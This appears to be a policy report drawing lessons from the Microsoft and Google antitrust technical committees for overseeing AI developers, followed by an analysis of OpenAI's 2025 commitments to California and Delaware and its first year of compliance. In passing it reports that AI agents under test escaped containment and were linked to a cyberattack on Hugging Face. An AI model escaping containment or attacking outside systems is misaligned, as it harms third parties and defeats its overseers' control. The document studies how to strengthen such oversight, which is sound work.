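The ban on tying products together had an exception for "developing integrated products", but the decree did not define "integrated". Microsoft was by then including its web browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95 and did not let computer makers remove it. In October 1997 the Department of Justice asked Jackson to hold Microsoft in contempt and fine it $1 million a day. He refused because contempt requires a clear provision and this one was ambiguous, but he ordered Microsoft to stop requiring computer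 makers to install the browser while the case continued.

Microsoft appealed and won. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998), Judge Stephen Williams of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, tested each side's reading of "integrated products" against two cases that the decree had clearly settled. The decree had to stop Microsoft from forcing computer makers to take two separate products, MS-DOS and Windows 3.11, together, and it had to allow Windows 95, which merged the functions of both. The government's reading would have banned Windows 95, while Microsoft's would have allowed the company to put any two disks in one box and call them integrated.

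Under Williams's own definition, a product was integrated if it combined functions in a way that offered advantages a buyer could not get by combining separate products. Microsoft needed only "a plausible claim" of some advantage, because courts are poorly equipped to judge software design. The company could easily meet that test, since other parts of Windows used the browser's code, for example to show previews of files.

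The drafters nearly defined "integrated products", and the words they left out became central to the case four years later. During the negotiations, Microsoft proposed protecting integrated products "that provide technological benefits to end users", then withdrew those words and told the government that the change was not substantive.

The government had already filed a new antitrust suit in May 1998. In 2001 the same appeals court held that some of the ways Microsoft bound its browser to Windows were illegal. The exception in the decree had therefore protected conduct that violated antitrust law. By then Netscape, the main rival browser, had lost most of its users.

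A similar exception could make an AI decree fail. If the decree required outside testing before a developer released a new model but exempted "updates to existing models", the developer could avoid the testing by calling a much more capable system an update. The exception needs a measurable limit, such as a maximum rise in scores on agreed tests of dangerous abilities.

Jackson had also sought expert help by appointing Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who specialized in technology, as a special master to gather evidence and propose findings on the dispute. Microsoft had not consented, and the appeals court ordered Jackson to revoke or revise the appointment. A government that wants an expert to help resolve technical disputes should therefore obtain the company's consent in the decree.

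### How Microsoft's technical committee worked

The second decree did provide for experts. After the 2001 ruling, the Department of Justice and nine states settled with Microsoft, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the decree in November 2002. She approved it on condition that the parties change the terms on the court's jurisdiction so that she could act on enforcement without waiting for either side to ask. States that had held out for stricter terms received a nearly identical judgment.

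The decree barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed rival software and required it to let them hide its own. It also set up the technical committee. William Page, a law professor, and Seldon Childers, a law student who had been a software developer, studied the committee's work. Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, list its main features:

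- **Selection.** Microsoft chose one member, the government chose another, and those two chose the third. All three had to be software experts without ties to Microsoft or its opponents.
- **Access.** They could read Microsoft's source code, interview its staff, demand information and investigate complaints.
- **Payment.** Microsoft paid the committee's reasonable expenses, including the salaries of the staff it hired.
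- **Reports.** The committee reported to the government every six months, and also whenever it found a violation.

The committee worked for the government and was not a neutral judge. The government could not use the committee's findings directly in court, so it had to treat them as leads and gather its own evidence. This may have made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but in an urgent AI case, gathering evidence twice could waste valuable time. A decree could let the monitor's test records serve as evidence while keeping its private conversations with engineers out of court.

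The committee also tested Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before Microsoft released them. This is a useful precedent for an AI decree that gives an outside monitor access to unreleased products.

### Testing the documentation by writing software from it

The committee spent most of its effort on one clause, which required Microsoft to license its communications protocols. These are the rules that computers on a network follow when, for example, an office PC saves a file on a central server. The government feared that Microsoft would make Windows work better with its own server software than with competitors'. If rivals could use the same protocols, their server software might one day weaken the Windows monopoly.

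Other companies needed documentation to use the protocols, and Microsoft had never written full documentation even for itself. Ten technical writers produced more than 5,000 pages by August 2002. The government reviewed the program and objected to the license terms in July 2003, but raised no concern about the content of the documents.

The defects in the documentation became clear when the committee's engineers used it to write small working programs for each protocol. Whenever they got stuck or found that the documentation did not match what happened on the network, they reported the problem to Microsoft, with a deadline for an answer. By February 2006 they had reported more than 1,000 problems, and Microsoft had resolved about 300.

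The committee also reviewed 58 of Microsoft's proposed fixes for the most urgent problems and found that only five worked completely, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006). Microsoft then assigned more senior engineers and improved its quality checks, and about 66% of a later group of 37 fixes appeared to work.

Even so, Microsoft concluded that it could not repair the documentation one problem at a time and agreed to rewrite much of it. Robert Muglia, a senior vice president and an experienced engineer, took charge of the work, and the modified decree required Microsoft to keep him in that role. Microsoft also agreed to extend the protocol terms by two years, to November 2009.

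| Date | State of the documentation | People at Microsoft working on it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Microsoft delivers the first version | 10 |
| May 2006 | Microsoft decides to rewrite much of it | More than 210 |
| January 2008 | The rewrite is complete, but testing is far from finished | 630 |
| April 2011 | Microsoft and the committee have resolved nearly all the reported problems | More than 400 |

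An accountant using the methods of Google's and Facebook's privacy assessors could have confirmed in 2003 that Microsoft had 5,000 pages of documentation, a licensing program and staff assigned to both, even though the documentation was badly flawed. The committee found the flaws by using the documentation as a customer would have to. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be to give independent engineers the written containment procedure and have them build and attack a test environment that follows it.

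### What the committee could not fix

The committee was much better at finding errors in the documents it received than at finding what Microsoft had left out. Microsoft first counted about 100 protocols. In early 2007 it reported around 30 more, about ten of which should have been in the original set, although the committee had had access to the source code for about four years. Two outside firms then helped search the code for other omissions. An AI monitor could face the same problem with a developer's list of models and tests. It should compare the list with computing records, which would show large training runs the developer had not reported.

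The experts also could not make Microsoft work faster. The judge had expected the documentation by February 2003 at the latest, but it was still incomplete almost five years later. In October 2005 the government said it was pleased with the committee's progress and Microsoft's cooperation, and expected the work to end the following summer. Three months later the government publicly criticized Microsoft for committing too few resources, and by May 2006 the two sides were starting the work over.

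The committee could report failures but could not fine Microsoft for them, and the government never asked the judge to find a violation of the protocol clause. The European Commission, which had ordered Microsoft to document an overlapping set of protocols, fined it €280.5 million in July 2006 for inadequate work. The European pressure probably helped the American program too, since Microsoft and the committee based their new specification on one that Microsoft had already agreed on with the Commission's monitor.

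In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the decree's other terms by two years because of the delay. Page and Childers (2009) note in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* that some of the states requested the extension and the Department of Justice opposed it. She held Microsoft solely responsible for the delay, but she did not find a pattern of willful violations and praised the company's cooperation. A company can therefore cooperate and still fail repeatedly, so a monitor's report should measure cooperation and compliance separately.

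Some disagreements were about what the decree meant, which no engineering test could settle. In 2008 the committee wanted further documents explaining how groups of protocols worked together. Microsoft argued that the decree did not require them but agreed to write 19. If it had refused, the judge would have had to decide whether the decree required them, much as Williams had to decide what "integrated products" meant.

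#### How good the documentation had to be

Kollar-Kotelly required documentation that was "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable". Page and Childers object that in practice this meant documents in which the committee's engineers could find no problems. A commercial software company would stop correcting its documentation much earlier, once its customers could build what they needed. In their view, the committee had a strong incentive to keep looking for problems because it had a single target and no limit on its budget. They would have judged Microsoft by how well it responded to real developers' needs.

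The last months of the decree give this criticism some support. The parties had agreed that the committee would stop submitting new problems on January 1, 2011. According to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft’s Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011), the committee found so many problems in December that 6,018 were open at the end of the month, many times the previous peak. This increase happened without the documentation suddenly becoming worse. The count depended partly on how hard the engineers looked, so it was a poor measure of compliance.

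The standard that Page and Childers prefer also has a weakness. A normal software company loses sales if its documentation is bad, but Microsoft had little reason to help companies that might weaken its monopoly. Few developers would start an expensive product based on documents they could not trust, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the documentation was good.

The parties to an AI decree would do better to agree on a pass mark before testing starts. They could rank possible defects by severity, require the developer to fix every serious one, and set an acceptable rate for the rest, measured on a random sample.

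In early 2011 the committee did some of the repairs itself, taking over the documents on one subject and revising them for Microsoft to publish. This helped finish the work on time, and the decree expired on May 12. But a monitor that repairs a developer's safeguards should not be the only one to test them afterwards.

### Whether the decree restored competition

The Department of Justice judged the decree a success. In *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), it noted that almost every market for the kinds of software the decree protected, such as web browsers and media players, was more competitive than in 2002. It also credited the decree with helping to create conditions in which cloud services and mobile devices could challenge Windows, and it called the committee's members and staff "invaluable".

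Page and Childers reached the opposite conclusion about the protocol program, arguing that most developers did not want the protocols at any price because they had other ways to make their products work with Windows. By June 2007 only 29 companies had taken the licenses that normally carried a royalty, even though Microsoft had cut its license prices, advertised in national newspapers and offered 500 hours of free technical support. None of the licensees' products seemed likely to rival Windows. Two licensees came to Microsoft's first testing event, and one used its permanent laboratory. The government surveyed companies about whether they wanted the protocols only after the decree had required Microsoft to license them.

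Later numbers were better but inconclusive. By April 2011 there were 49 licensees, 24 of which were shipping products. People had also downloaded the documents more than 574,000 times since Microsoft put them online for free in 2008, but downloads do not show that anyone built a competing product.

The two assessments partly concern different things. The decree's bans on retaliation and exclusive deals may have protected new browsers even if the protocol program achieved little. But the Department of Justice offered no way to separate the decree's effect from the growth of the internet and the arrival of smartphones, which might have weakened Microsoft anyway. Page and Childers have stronger evidence on the protocols because they could count licensees and products. However, they wrote before the program ended, and their count could not include companies that later used the free documents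 without a license.

Their objection about demand applies to only some AI safety terms. If a decree required a developer to share its monitoring tools with competitors, the government should first ask whether the competitors want them. But a duty to contain dangerous agents would benefit the public whether or not any other company used the developer's methods. The government would still need evidence that the required methods reduce the danger, since a monitor can only confirm that the company used them.

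### Europe's browser-choice screen

Microsoft's next European agreement went wrong in a much simpler way. The European Commission had accused the company of harming competition by including Internet Explorer with Windows. In December 2009, the Commission accepted Microsoft's binding commitment to show European Windows users a screen for choosing a rival browser for five years.

In May 2011 the screen stopped appearing on computers with Windows 7 Service Pack 1, a large software update. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The failure lasted about 14 months, until July 2012, and the Commission found that about 15 million users did not see the screen. In December 2011, seven months into the failure, Microsoft told the Commission in its compliance report that it was keeping its promise.

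The Commission had relied on Microsoft to report its own compliance. A tester could probably have found the problem in an afternoon by setting up a new computer with the update and checking whether the browser choice screen appeared. Joaquín Almunia, the EU's competition commissioner, later conceded that the Commission had been naive to leave the monitoring to Microsoft.

The Commission had a legal reason to be cautious about outside monitors, because a European court had ruled in 2007 that it could not force Microsoft to accept and pay for the monitor who checked its protocols. But the browser terms were a voluntary commitment, so the Commission could have asked Microsoft to agree to a monitor as part of the deal.

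In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €37 for each affected user. This was roughly 1% of the company's annual revenue, and the legal maximum was 10%. The fine probably made other companies take their commitments more seriously, but it could not restore the choice users had missed.

AI developers also update their systems often, and an update can accidentally disable a safeguard. The agreement should require a new test of each important safeguard after every major update, and the monitor should repeat some of those tests on the version customers use.

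### Google's earlier promises

Google made two agreements with American antitrust authorities before the search case, and neither created a technical committee. The first concerned its $700 million purchase of ITA Software, which made software that travel websites used to find and price flights. The Department of Justice feared that Google would cut off competing travel sites or give them a worse product. A decree that a court entered in October 2011 required Google to keep licensing and improving the software for five years and to keep ITA customers' confidential information away from its own travel service.

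The decree relied heavily on those customers, who could send complaints through a formal channel and take some pricing disputes to arbitration. This made sense because a travel site would notice quickly if its flight data got worse, and it had a commercial reason to object. Outsiders usually cannot see an AI developer's internal tests, so an AI decree could not rely on complaints to the same extent.

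The second agreement was only a letter. In January 2013 the FTC closed an investigation of Google's search business after Google promised to let websites keep their content out of services such as Google Shopping without losing their place in ordinary search results. Google also promised to make it easier for advertisers to manage campaigns on Google and its competitors together. Some FTC commissioners objected that the agency should have used a consent order, as it normally did.

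Google's promises expired in December 2017. The company said it would continue the practices, but from then on it could change them whenever it chose. An AI developer's letter promising to test its models would have the same weakness. A fixed term can also end just as the models become more dangerous.

### The committee in the Google search case

Google's current technical committee came from a judgment imposed after a trial. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered other remedies, and he decided most of the details in December. Google must disclose information about its search index, share certain user data, and supply search results and search ads to competitors (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The committee helps the government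 enforce these terms.

Mehta required Google's committee to have a broader range of expertise than Microsoft's, covering areas such as software engineering, AI, economics and data privacy. That suits the remedy, because sharing user data raises questions about both privacy and whether the data is useful. Members can examine Google's source code and algorithms but must keep what they learn confidential.

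#### Generative AI

The case was about search, but the remedies also cover generative AI products such as Google's Gemini app. Mehta made new findings about these products during the remedies stage because people increasingly use them to look for information. He barred Google from using exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or Gemini. The aim was to prevent Google from using its power in search to dominate generative AI too.

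The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that this goes too far. WLF (2026) told the appeals court that the judgment covers generative AI markets where no one had proved a violation, and that it creates improper ongoing supervision by the court. WLF relies partly on the Microsoft rulings.

Those rulings help Google less than they appear to. In 2004 the same appeals court upheld Microsoft's protocol clause, although no one had proved that Microsoft misused its protocols. The judges warned that it is hard to write a remedy for conduct that has not yet broken the law, but they accepted that a remedy may extend to a new technology if it is closely enough connected to the monopoly. The connection is arguably closer in Google's case, because a chatbot can answer many of the questions that people used to type into a search engine.

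The same problem would arise if California won its case against OpenAI at trial. A judge could more easily justify terms covering tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack than terms covering every dangerous ability a future model might have. OpenAI could agree to the broader terms in a settlement.

#### Where the case stood in late 2026

Both sides have appealed. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, announced Google's appeal on January 16 and its request to pause some of the remedies in the meantime. The Department of Justice and a group of states appealed on February 3, according to Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported that the states want the appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine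 on phones.

Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9. The court had not scheduled one by October 21, 2026, the date of the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States*.

The committee is working while the appeals continue. PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* reports that the part of the judgment covering the committee took effect immediately, while the other remedies took effect after 180 days and last six years. Mehta therefore had about six months to get the experts ready before Google's main duties began, and by March he was setting up the committee, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Google DOJ appeal remedies decision as US judge hires technical committee* (2026).

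The schedule was sensible, but the practical arrangements took longer. In a filing that August, eight months after Mehta settled the details of the judgment, the Department of Justice was still dealing with when the committee's staff could be made to testify and how Google would cover their costs if someone sued them over their work. The committee had by then formed its own company to employ them. A decree for an AI developer should have the contracts, insurance and confidentiality rules attached when the parties sign it, because otherwise the developer could release a new model while lawyers worked them out.

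Google also wanted access to the confidential information that other companies submit to the committee. The Department of Justice replied that the remedies would fail unless competitors could speak to the committee safely, and it quoted Mehta as wanting the experts to "gather as much information as they need". Google has a fair interest in answering accusations against it, and the committee could tell Google the substance of a technical complaint while withholding the source and any business secrets. An AI monitor would need a similar rule for researchers and employees who report safety problems, since a developer might identify them from a few details.

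Competitors can also influence the committee's work openly. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offered a blueprint for it in April. The contributors included people from DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, and adMarketplace, an advertising company. Such companies know where Google's data would be most useful, but they also stand to gain from a demanding interpretation of Google's duties. The committee should therefore test their suggestions against the judgment's text and evidence from companies with different interests.

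By October, Google and the government were arguing about the limits of the judgment. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that Google accused the government of demanding measures Judge Mehta never intended. The experts can tell Mehta what a measure would involve and whether it would work, but he will have to decide whether his order requires it.

The appeal also creates uncertainty because the higher court could remove or expand duties that the committee is already checking. A settlement normally rules out an appeal, so a monitor overseeing an AI developer under a settlement could start with terms that are much less likely to change.

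## OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware in their first year

OpenAI's safety commitments to California and Delaware rest on a signed memorandum of understanding (MOU) with one attorney general and a conditional statement from the other, rather than on a court order like the one Google's technical committee enforces. The attorneys general obtained these commitments in October 2025 in return for letting the company restructure. Over the next year OpenAI met most of the terms that an outsider could easily check, although its first annual report had not appeared by early December 2026. The most important terms depend on a board committee whose work is almost entirely private.

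### How charity law gave two states a say

OpenAI's original nonprofit is registered in Delaware and based in California, and clauses in its founding documents dedicate its assets permanently to a charitable purpose. According to The Markup (2025), a California deputy attorney general cited those clauses in December 2024 when he asked how OpenAI planned to move assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth.

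State attorneys general protect charitable assets because a charity's beneficiaries usually cannot do so themselves. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents these beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California had authority over OpenAI because its law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

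OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would still control. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public benefit.

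In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) argued that it had changed its structure over the years to pursue its mission while competing with for-profit companies. OpenAI also wrote in the letter that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's control, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. Obsolete's legal sources thought the law allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI proved that the restructuring would advance the mission.

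The final deal removed the caps on investors' profits and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion. Bonta promised not to object. Besides safety, he bargained for the MOU's first numbered term, which keeps both headquarters in California. OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising, like OpenAI, to benefit humanity. But OpenAI had made its promise as a charity, so California and Delaware could demand safety terms without first proving that it had broken any law.

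### The safety terms of the California MOU

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, has 28 numbered paragraphs. About half relate to safety, either directly or through the nonprofit's control of the company.

#### What directors may consider (paragraph 8)

The directors of a PBC normally balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Paragraph 8, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

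This is an unusually strong rule for a company with outside investors, but the mission it refers to does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies accountability at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that it would therefore be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. A director could sincerely favor releasing a model early because its benefits would reach people sooner. OpenAI says on its website that the mission requires advancing safety together with capability. That statement would help a state argue the opposite, but paragraph 8 makes only the mission's formal text binding.

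The rule applies to directors, but employees make most of the daily decisions about how to test a model. A state that suspected a breach would have to prove what the directors were thinking, using meeting minutes, messages or testimony.

#### The Safety and Security Committee (paragraphs 9 to 11)

Under paragraph 9, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. Paragraph 10 bars the SSC's chair from the company's board but lets him attend its meetings and see what its directors see. Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

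These are broad powers, but the MOU does not require the SSC to use them. The committee does not have to review every model, meet on a schedule or explain its decisions. OpenAI's staff also do not have to tell the committee when a test goes wrong. The chair is entitled to the information the directors receive, so an incident that managers do not report to them may not reach him either.

The scope of the approval right is also unclear. Paragraph 9 requires it to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring but does not describe that practice, and the MOU does not define "safety and security". The contract, a copy of which OpenAI must give the attorney general, may be clearer. If it is not, a judge would have to work out from testimony what the SSC used to approve.

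The Hugging Face attack grew out of tests of unreleased models, so it also exposed uncertainty about whether the SSC can stop such tests. Paragraph 9 covers development, so the SSC can probably demand safeguards for tests, but the strongest measure named in paragraph 11 is halting a release. A better clause would expressly allow the committee to stop a test or a training run.

#### Board seats, reports and meetings (paragraphs 14, 17 and 18)

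When OpenAI signed the MOU, Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chaired the SSC, was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. The other directors therefore supervised a company that they also ran. Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director who served only on the nonprofit's board.

Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish reports at least once a year that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". It does not require the company to report failures, so a list of achievements might satisfy it.

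Paragraph 18 requires senior company officials to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations". The meetings let the state ask about safety regularly, but the paragraph leaves out the SSC, whose members should know most about it.

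#### Advance notice of changes (paragraphs 19 and 20)

The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the special shares that let the nonprofit appoint the company's directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Under paragraph 20, the attorney general can hire experts to review these transactions and charge the reasonable cost to the nonprofit. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period.

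Notice gives the state time to investigate or go to court, but not a veto. None of the four changes concerns safety practices, so paragraph 19 would let OpenAI dismiss its monitoring staff or rewrite its safety framework without notifying anyone. Paragraph 11 does require advance notice of a material change to the SSC's authority, but it sets no minimum period. If the attorney general wanted an expert to examine a containment failure, his office would have to pay the expert.

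### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection on October 28. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same central terms: directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety issues, the SSC remains part of the nonprofit and can halt releases, and the SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board. Jennings also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

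The most detailed public comparison of the two documents is by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. The comparison matches nearly every California term with a numbered paragraph in Delaware's statement, but the duty to give notice before moving a headquarters out of California has no Delaware counterpart.

The two agreements differ more in legal form than in terms. OpenAI and California both signed the MOU, while Delaware's document is a statement by its attorney general, Jennings, of the conditions on which she would not object. Delaware may still be better placed to act against directors, because the MOU applies Delaware law to their duties and Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Having two enforcers also helps if one office loses interest. According to Obsolete, both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court.

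### How California could enforce the MOU

The MOU is probably a binding contract, because California gave up its objection in return for OpenAI's terms and both sides agreed to take disputes to San Francisco Superior Court (paragraph 24). The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing (paragraph 27), which makes it formally more durable than an FTC order that lapses after 20 years.

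Two features of the text could make the MOU harder to enforce. First, many of the terms appear under the heading "Representations", so OpenAI might argue that some of them describe its plans without promising anything, though the words "It is therefore agreed" directly after that heading weaken the argument. Second, only the nonprofit signed for OpenAI, although several terms set out what the company "will" do. A court might well hold the company to those terms anyway, because the MOU defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries and the nonprofit appoints the company's directors. The state could have avoided the question by having the company sign too.

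If the SSC ordered a delay and OpenAI released the model anyway, California would have to discover the release, sue, prove the breach and persuade a judge to order compliance. The company would risk contempt only if it then disobeyed the judge's order. Under a consent decree, the state would already have a court order. The MOU also sets no penalties, and ordinary contract damages would be hard to calculate because the state itself might lose no money.

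California could take the more drastic step of challenging the restructuring if OpenAI seriously misled it. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information (paragraphs 22 and 28). But investors have since put money into the new company, and a judge would be very reluctant to undo the deal over a late report or a missed meeting, so the threat is credible only for the worst violations.

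The MOU also does not establish a standing monitor or require OpenAI to report incidents. Bonta therefore had to rely on subpoenas to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the two sides now dispute how fully OpenAI answered them. If the MOU had required incident reports, withholding them would have breached it.

### The first year, term by term

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance in a September 2026 report. The report's five signatories work for Encode AI, an advocacy group, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The ratings come from OpenAI's opponents, but the report gives evidence for each term and credits OpenAI in several places. The table lists the ratings alongside what was publicly known by early December.

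| Paragraph | Term | Public evidence | Campaigners' rating, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety | The rule is in the company's charter, but records of board decisions are private | Potentially noncompliant |
| 9 | The SSC has a contractual approval right | OpenAI has not published the contract | Presumed compliant |
| 10 | The SSC's chair serves only on the nonprofit's board | Kolter does | Presumed compliant |
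| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release | Kolter testified that it formally requested two delays | Compliant |
| 13 | The company supplies the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs | No sign of staff dedicated to the SSC | Potentially noncompliant |
| 14 | A second director serves only the nonprofit | Paul Christiano joined on September 9 | To be determined |
| 17 | The company publishes a report each year | None found | To be determined |
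| 18 | OpenAI meets the attorney general's office regularly | Dates and subjects are private | Presumed compliant |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of listed changes | No known change required notice | Presumed compliant |

"Presumed compliant" often means only that no outsider has seen a breach. The attorney general may know much more, because his office is entitled to the SSC's contract and the regular meetings.

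#### What the SSC did

The best evidence that the SSC has used its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

This sworn testimony shows that the SSC has used its powers to delay models. But Kolter chairs the committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or why. Some of the delays may have come before October 2025, because the SSC already had these powers in 2024. The testimony therefore cannot show whether the MOU strengthened the committee.

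Much less is known about the SSC's part in the 2026 incidents. Not For Private Gain identifies two decisions that an effective overseer would have wanted to hear about. The first came on June 27, when OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity with a cyberattack test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The second was the decision to resume testing on July 7. No public evidence shows whether anyone told the SSC about either decision, or about the earlier escapes. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack.

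The campaigners' rating of "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8, which they base on these events, goes further than the evidence. A test could be badly run because directors put profit first, but also because they never heard about the problem or misjudged the risk. Only putting profit first would clearly break paragraph 8. If the directors never heard about the problem, that would point to the lack of a duty to keep the SSC informed.

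#### Who works for the SSC

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grant programs but had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the SSC's role.

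The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by another group of critics on the agreement's first anniversary, says the MOU requires the nonprofit to staff the SSC properly. The MOU's actual requirement is weaker. Under paragraph 13, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could therefore have a strong claim to engineers and computing power, but the nonprofit has to ask for them, and nearly all the directors who would settle a disagreement also sit on the company's board.

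Those directors would have to overrule a company they also run, so an agreement that relies on an internal committee should set a minimum number of staff for the committee and let it hire them. Otherwise the committee may be able to check only what the company's employees choose to show it.

#### The second nonprofit-only director

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board about seven weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter became the only two of its 11 directors who serve only the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's September report still listed the seat as unfilled. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing is consistent with that motive but does not prove it, and the nonprofit gained a director with relevant expertise either way.

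Paragraph 14 is slightly ambiguous. It calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP stands for the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to the people on that board in October 2025, one of them should have left the company's board, and adding a newcomer would not be enough. It could also mean anyone on the nonprofit's board when the deadline arrived. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors stay off the company's board, which Christiano's appointment achieves. Nobody appears to have challenged OpenAI on this point, but taking an existing director off the company's board would have reduced the overlap between the boards, while a new appointment leaves every shared director in place.

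In July 2026, OpenAI added two more shared directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers. The MOU requires a majority of the company's board to be independent (paragraph 15), but that board decides which directors count as independent. Critics also object to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the MOU. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

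In May the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to examine, before OpenAI sold shares to the public, whether the company was keeping its commitments. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a coalition member, said in a press release from the Economic Security Project that Bonta needed to "revisit his agreement". Under the MOU, Bonta cannot change the terms alone, but he can investigate and sue.

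#### The annual report

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, so the natural deadline for its first annual report was late October 2026. No report seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI might reply that paragraph 17, which requires a report "at least annually", sets no date for the first one or lets it count by calendar year. Both readings are arguable, and the drafters could have prevented the dispute by naming a date.

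The delay matters because the report is the only document on OpenAI's conduct that the MOU requires the company to publish regularly. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain in the report how it interprets "safety and security", when the SSC has required safeguards or delayed a model, and what staff and funding the committee has. It also asked how OpenAI told the SSC about safety incidents and whether the committee's rights would survive a public sale of shares. The MOU requires none of this detail, so OpenAI could publish a report that left out the SSC and still claim to have complied.

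#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI presents the agreements as a success. In *Built to benefit everyone*, it described its new structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. It also said that nearly a year of constructive talks with the two attorneys general had led to several changes that improved the company.

OpenAI has also voluntarily accepted some outside scrutiny that the MOU does not require. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These organizations can probably learn more about OpenAI's technical safety than a quarterly meeting would reveal, but the MOU does not prevent OpenAI from ending the pilot.

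In its first assessment of the original deal, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, although it still considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the SSC. He added that much would depend on who sat on it, how active they were and how they were connected to OpenAI. A year later, the public knows only some of the SSC's members, and not how active they are or how they are connected to the company.

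### Why California sued under other laws

California's lawsuit over the attack does not appear to include a claim for breach of the MOU. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction does not mention the MOU. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) and Headwaters Wire report the same two claims.

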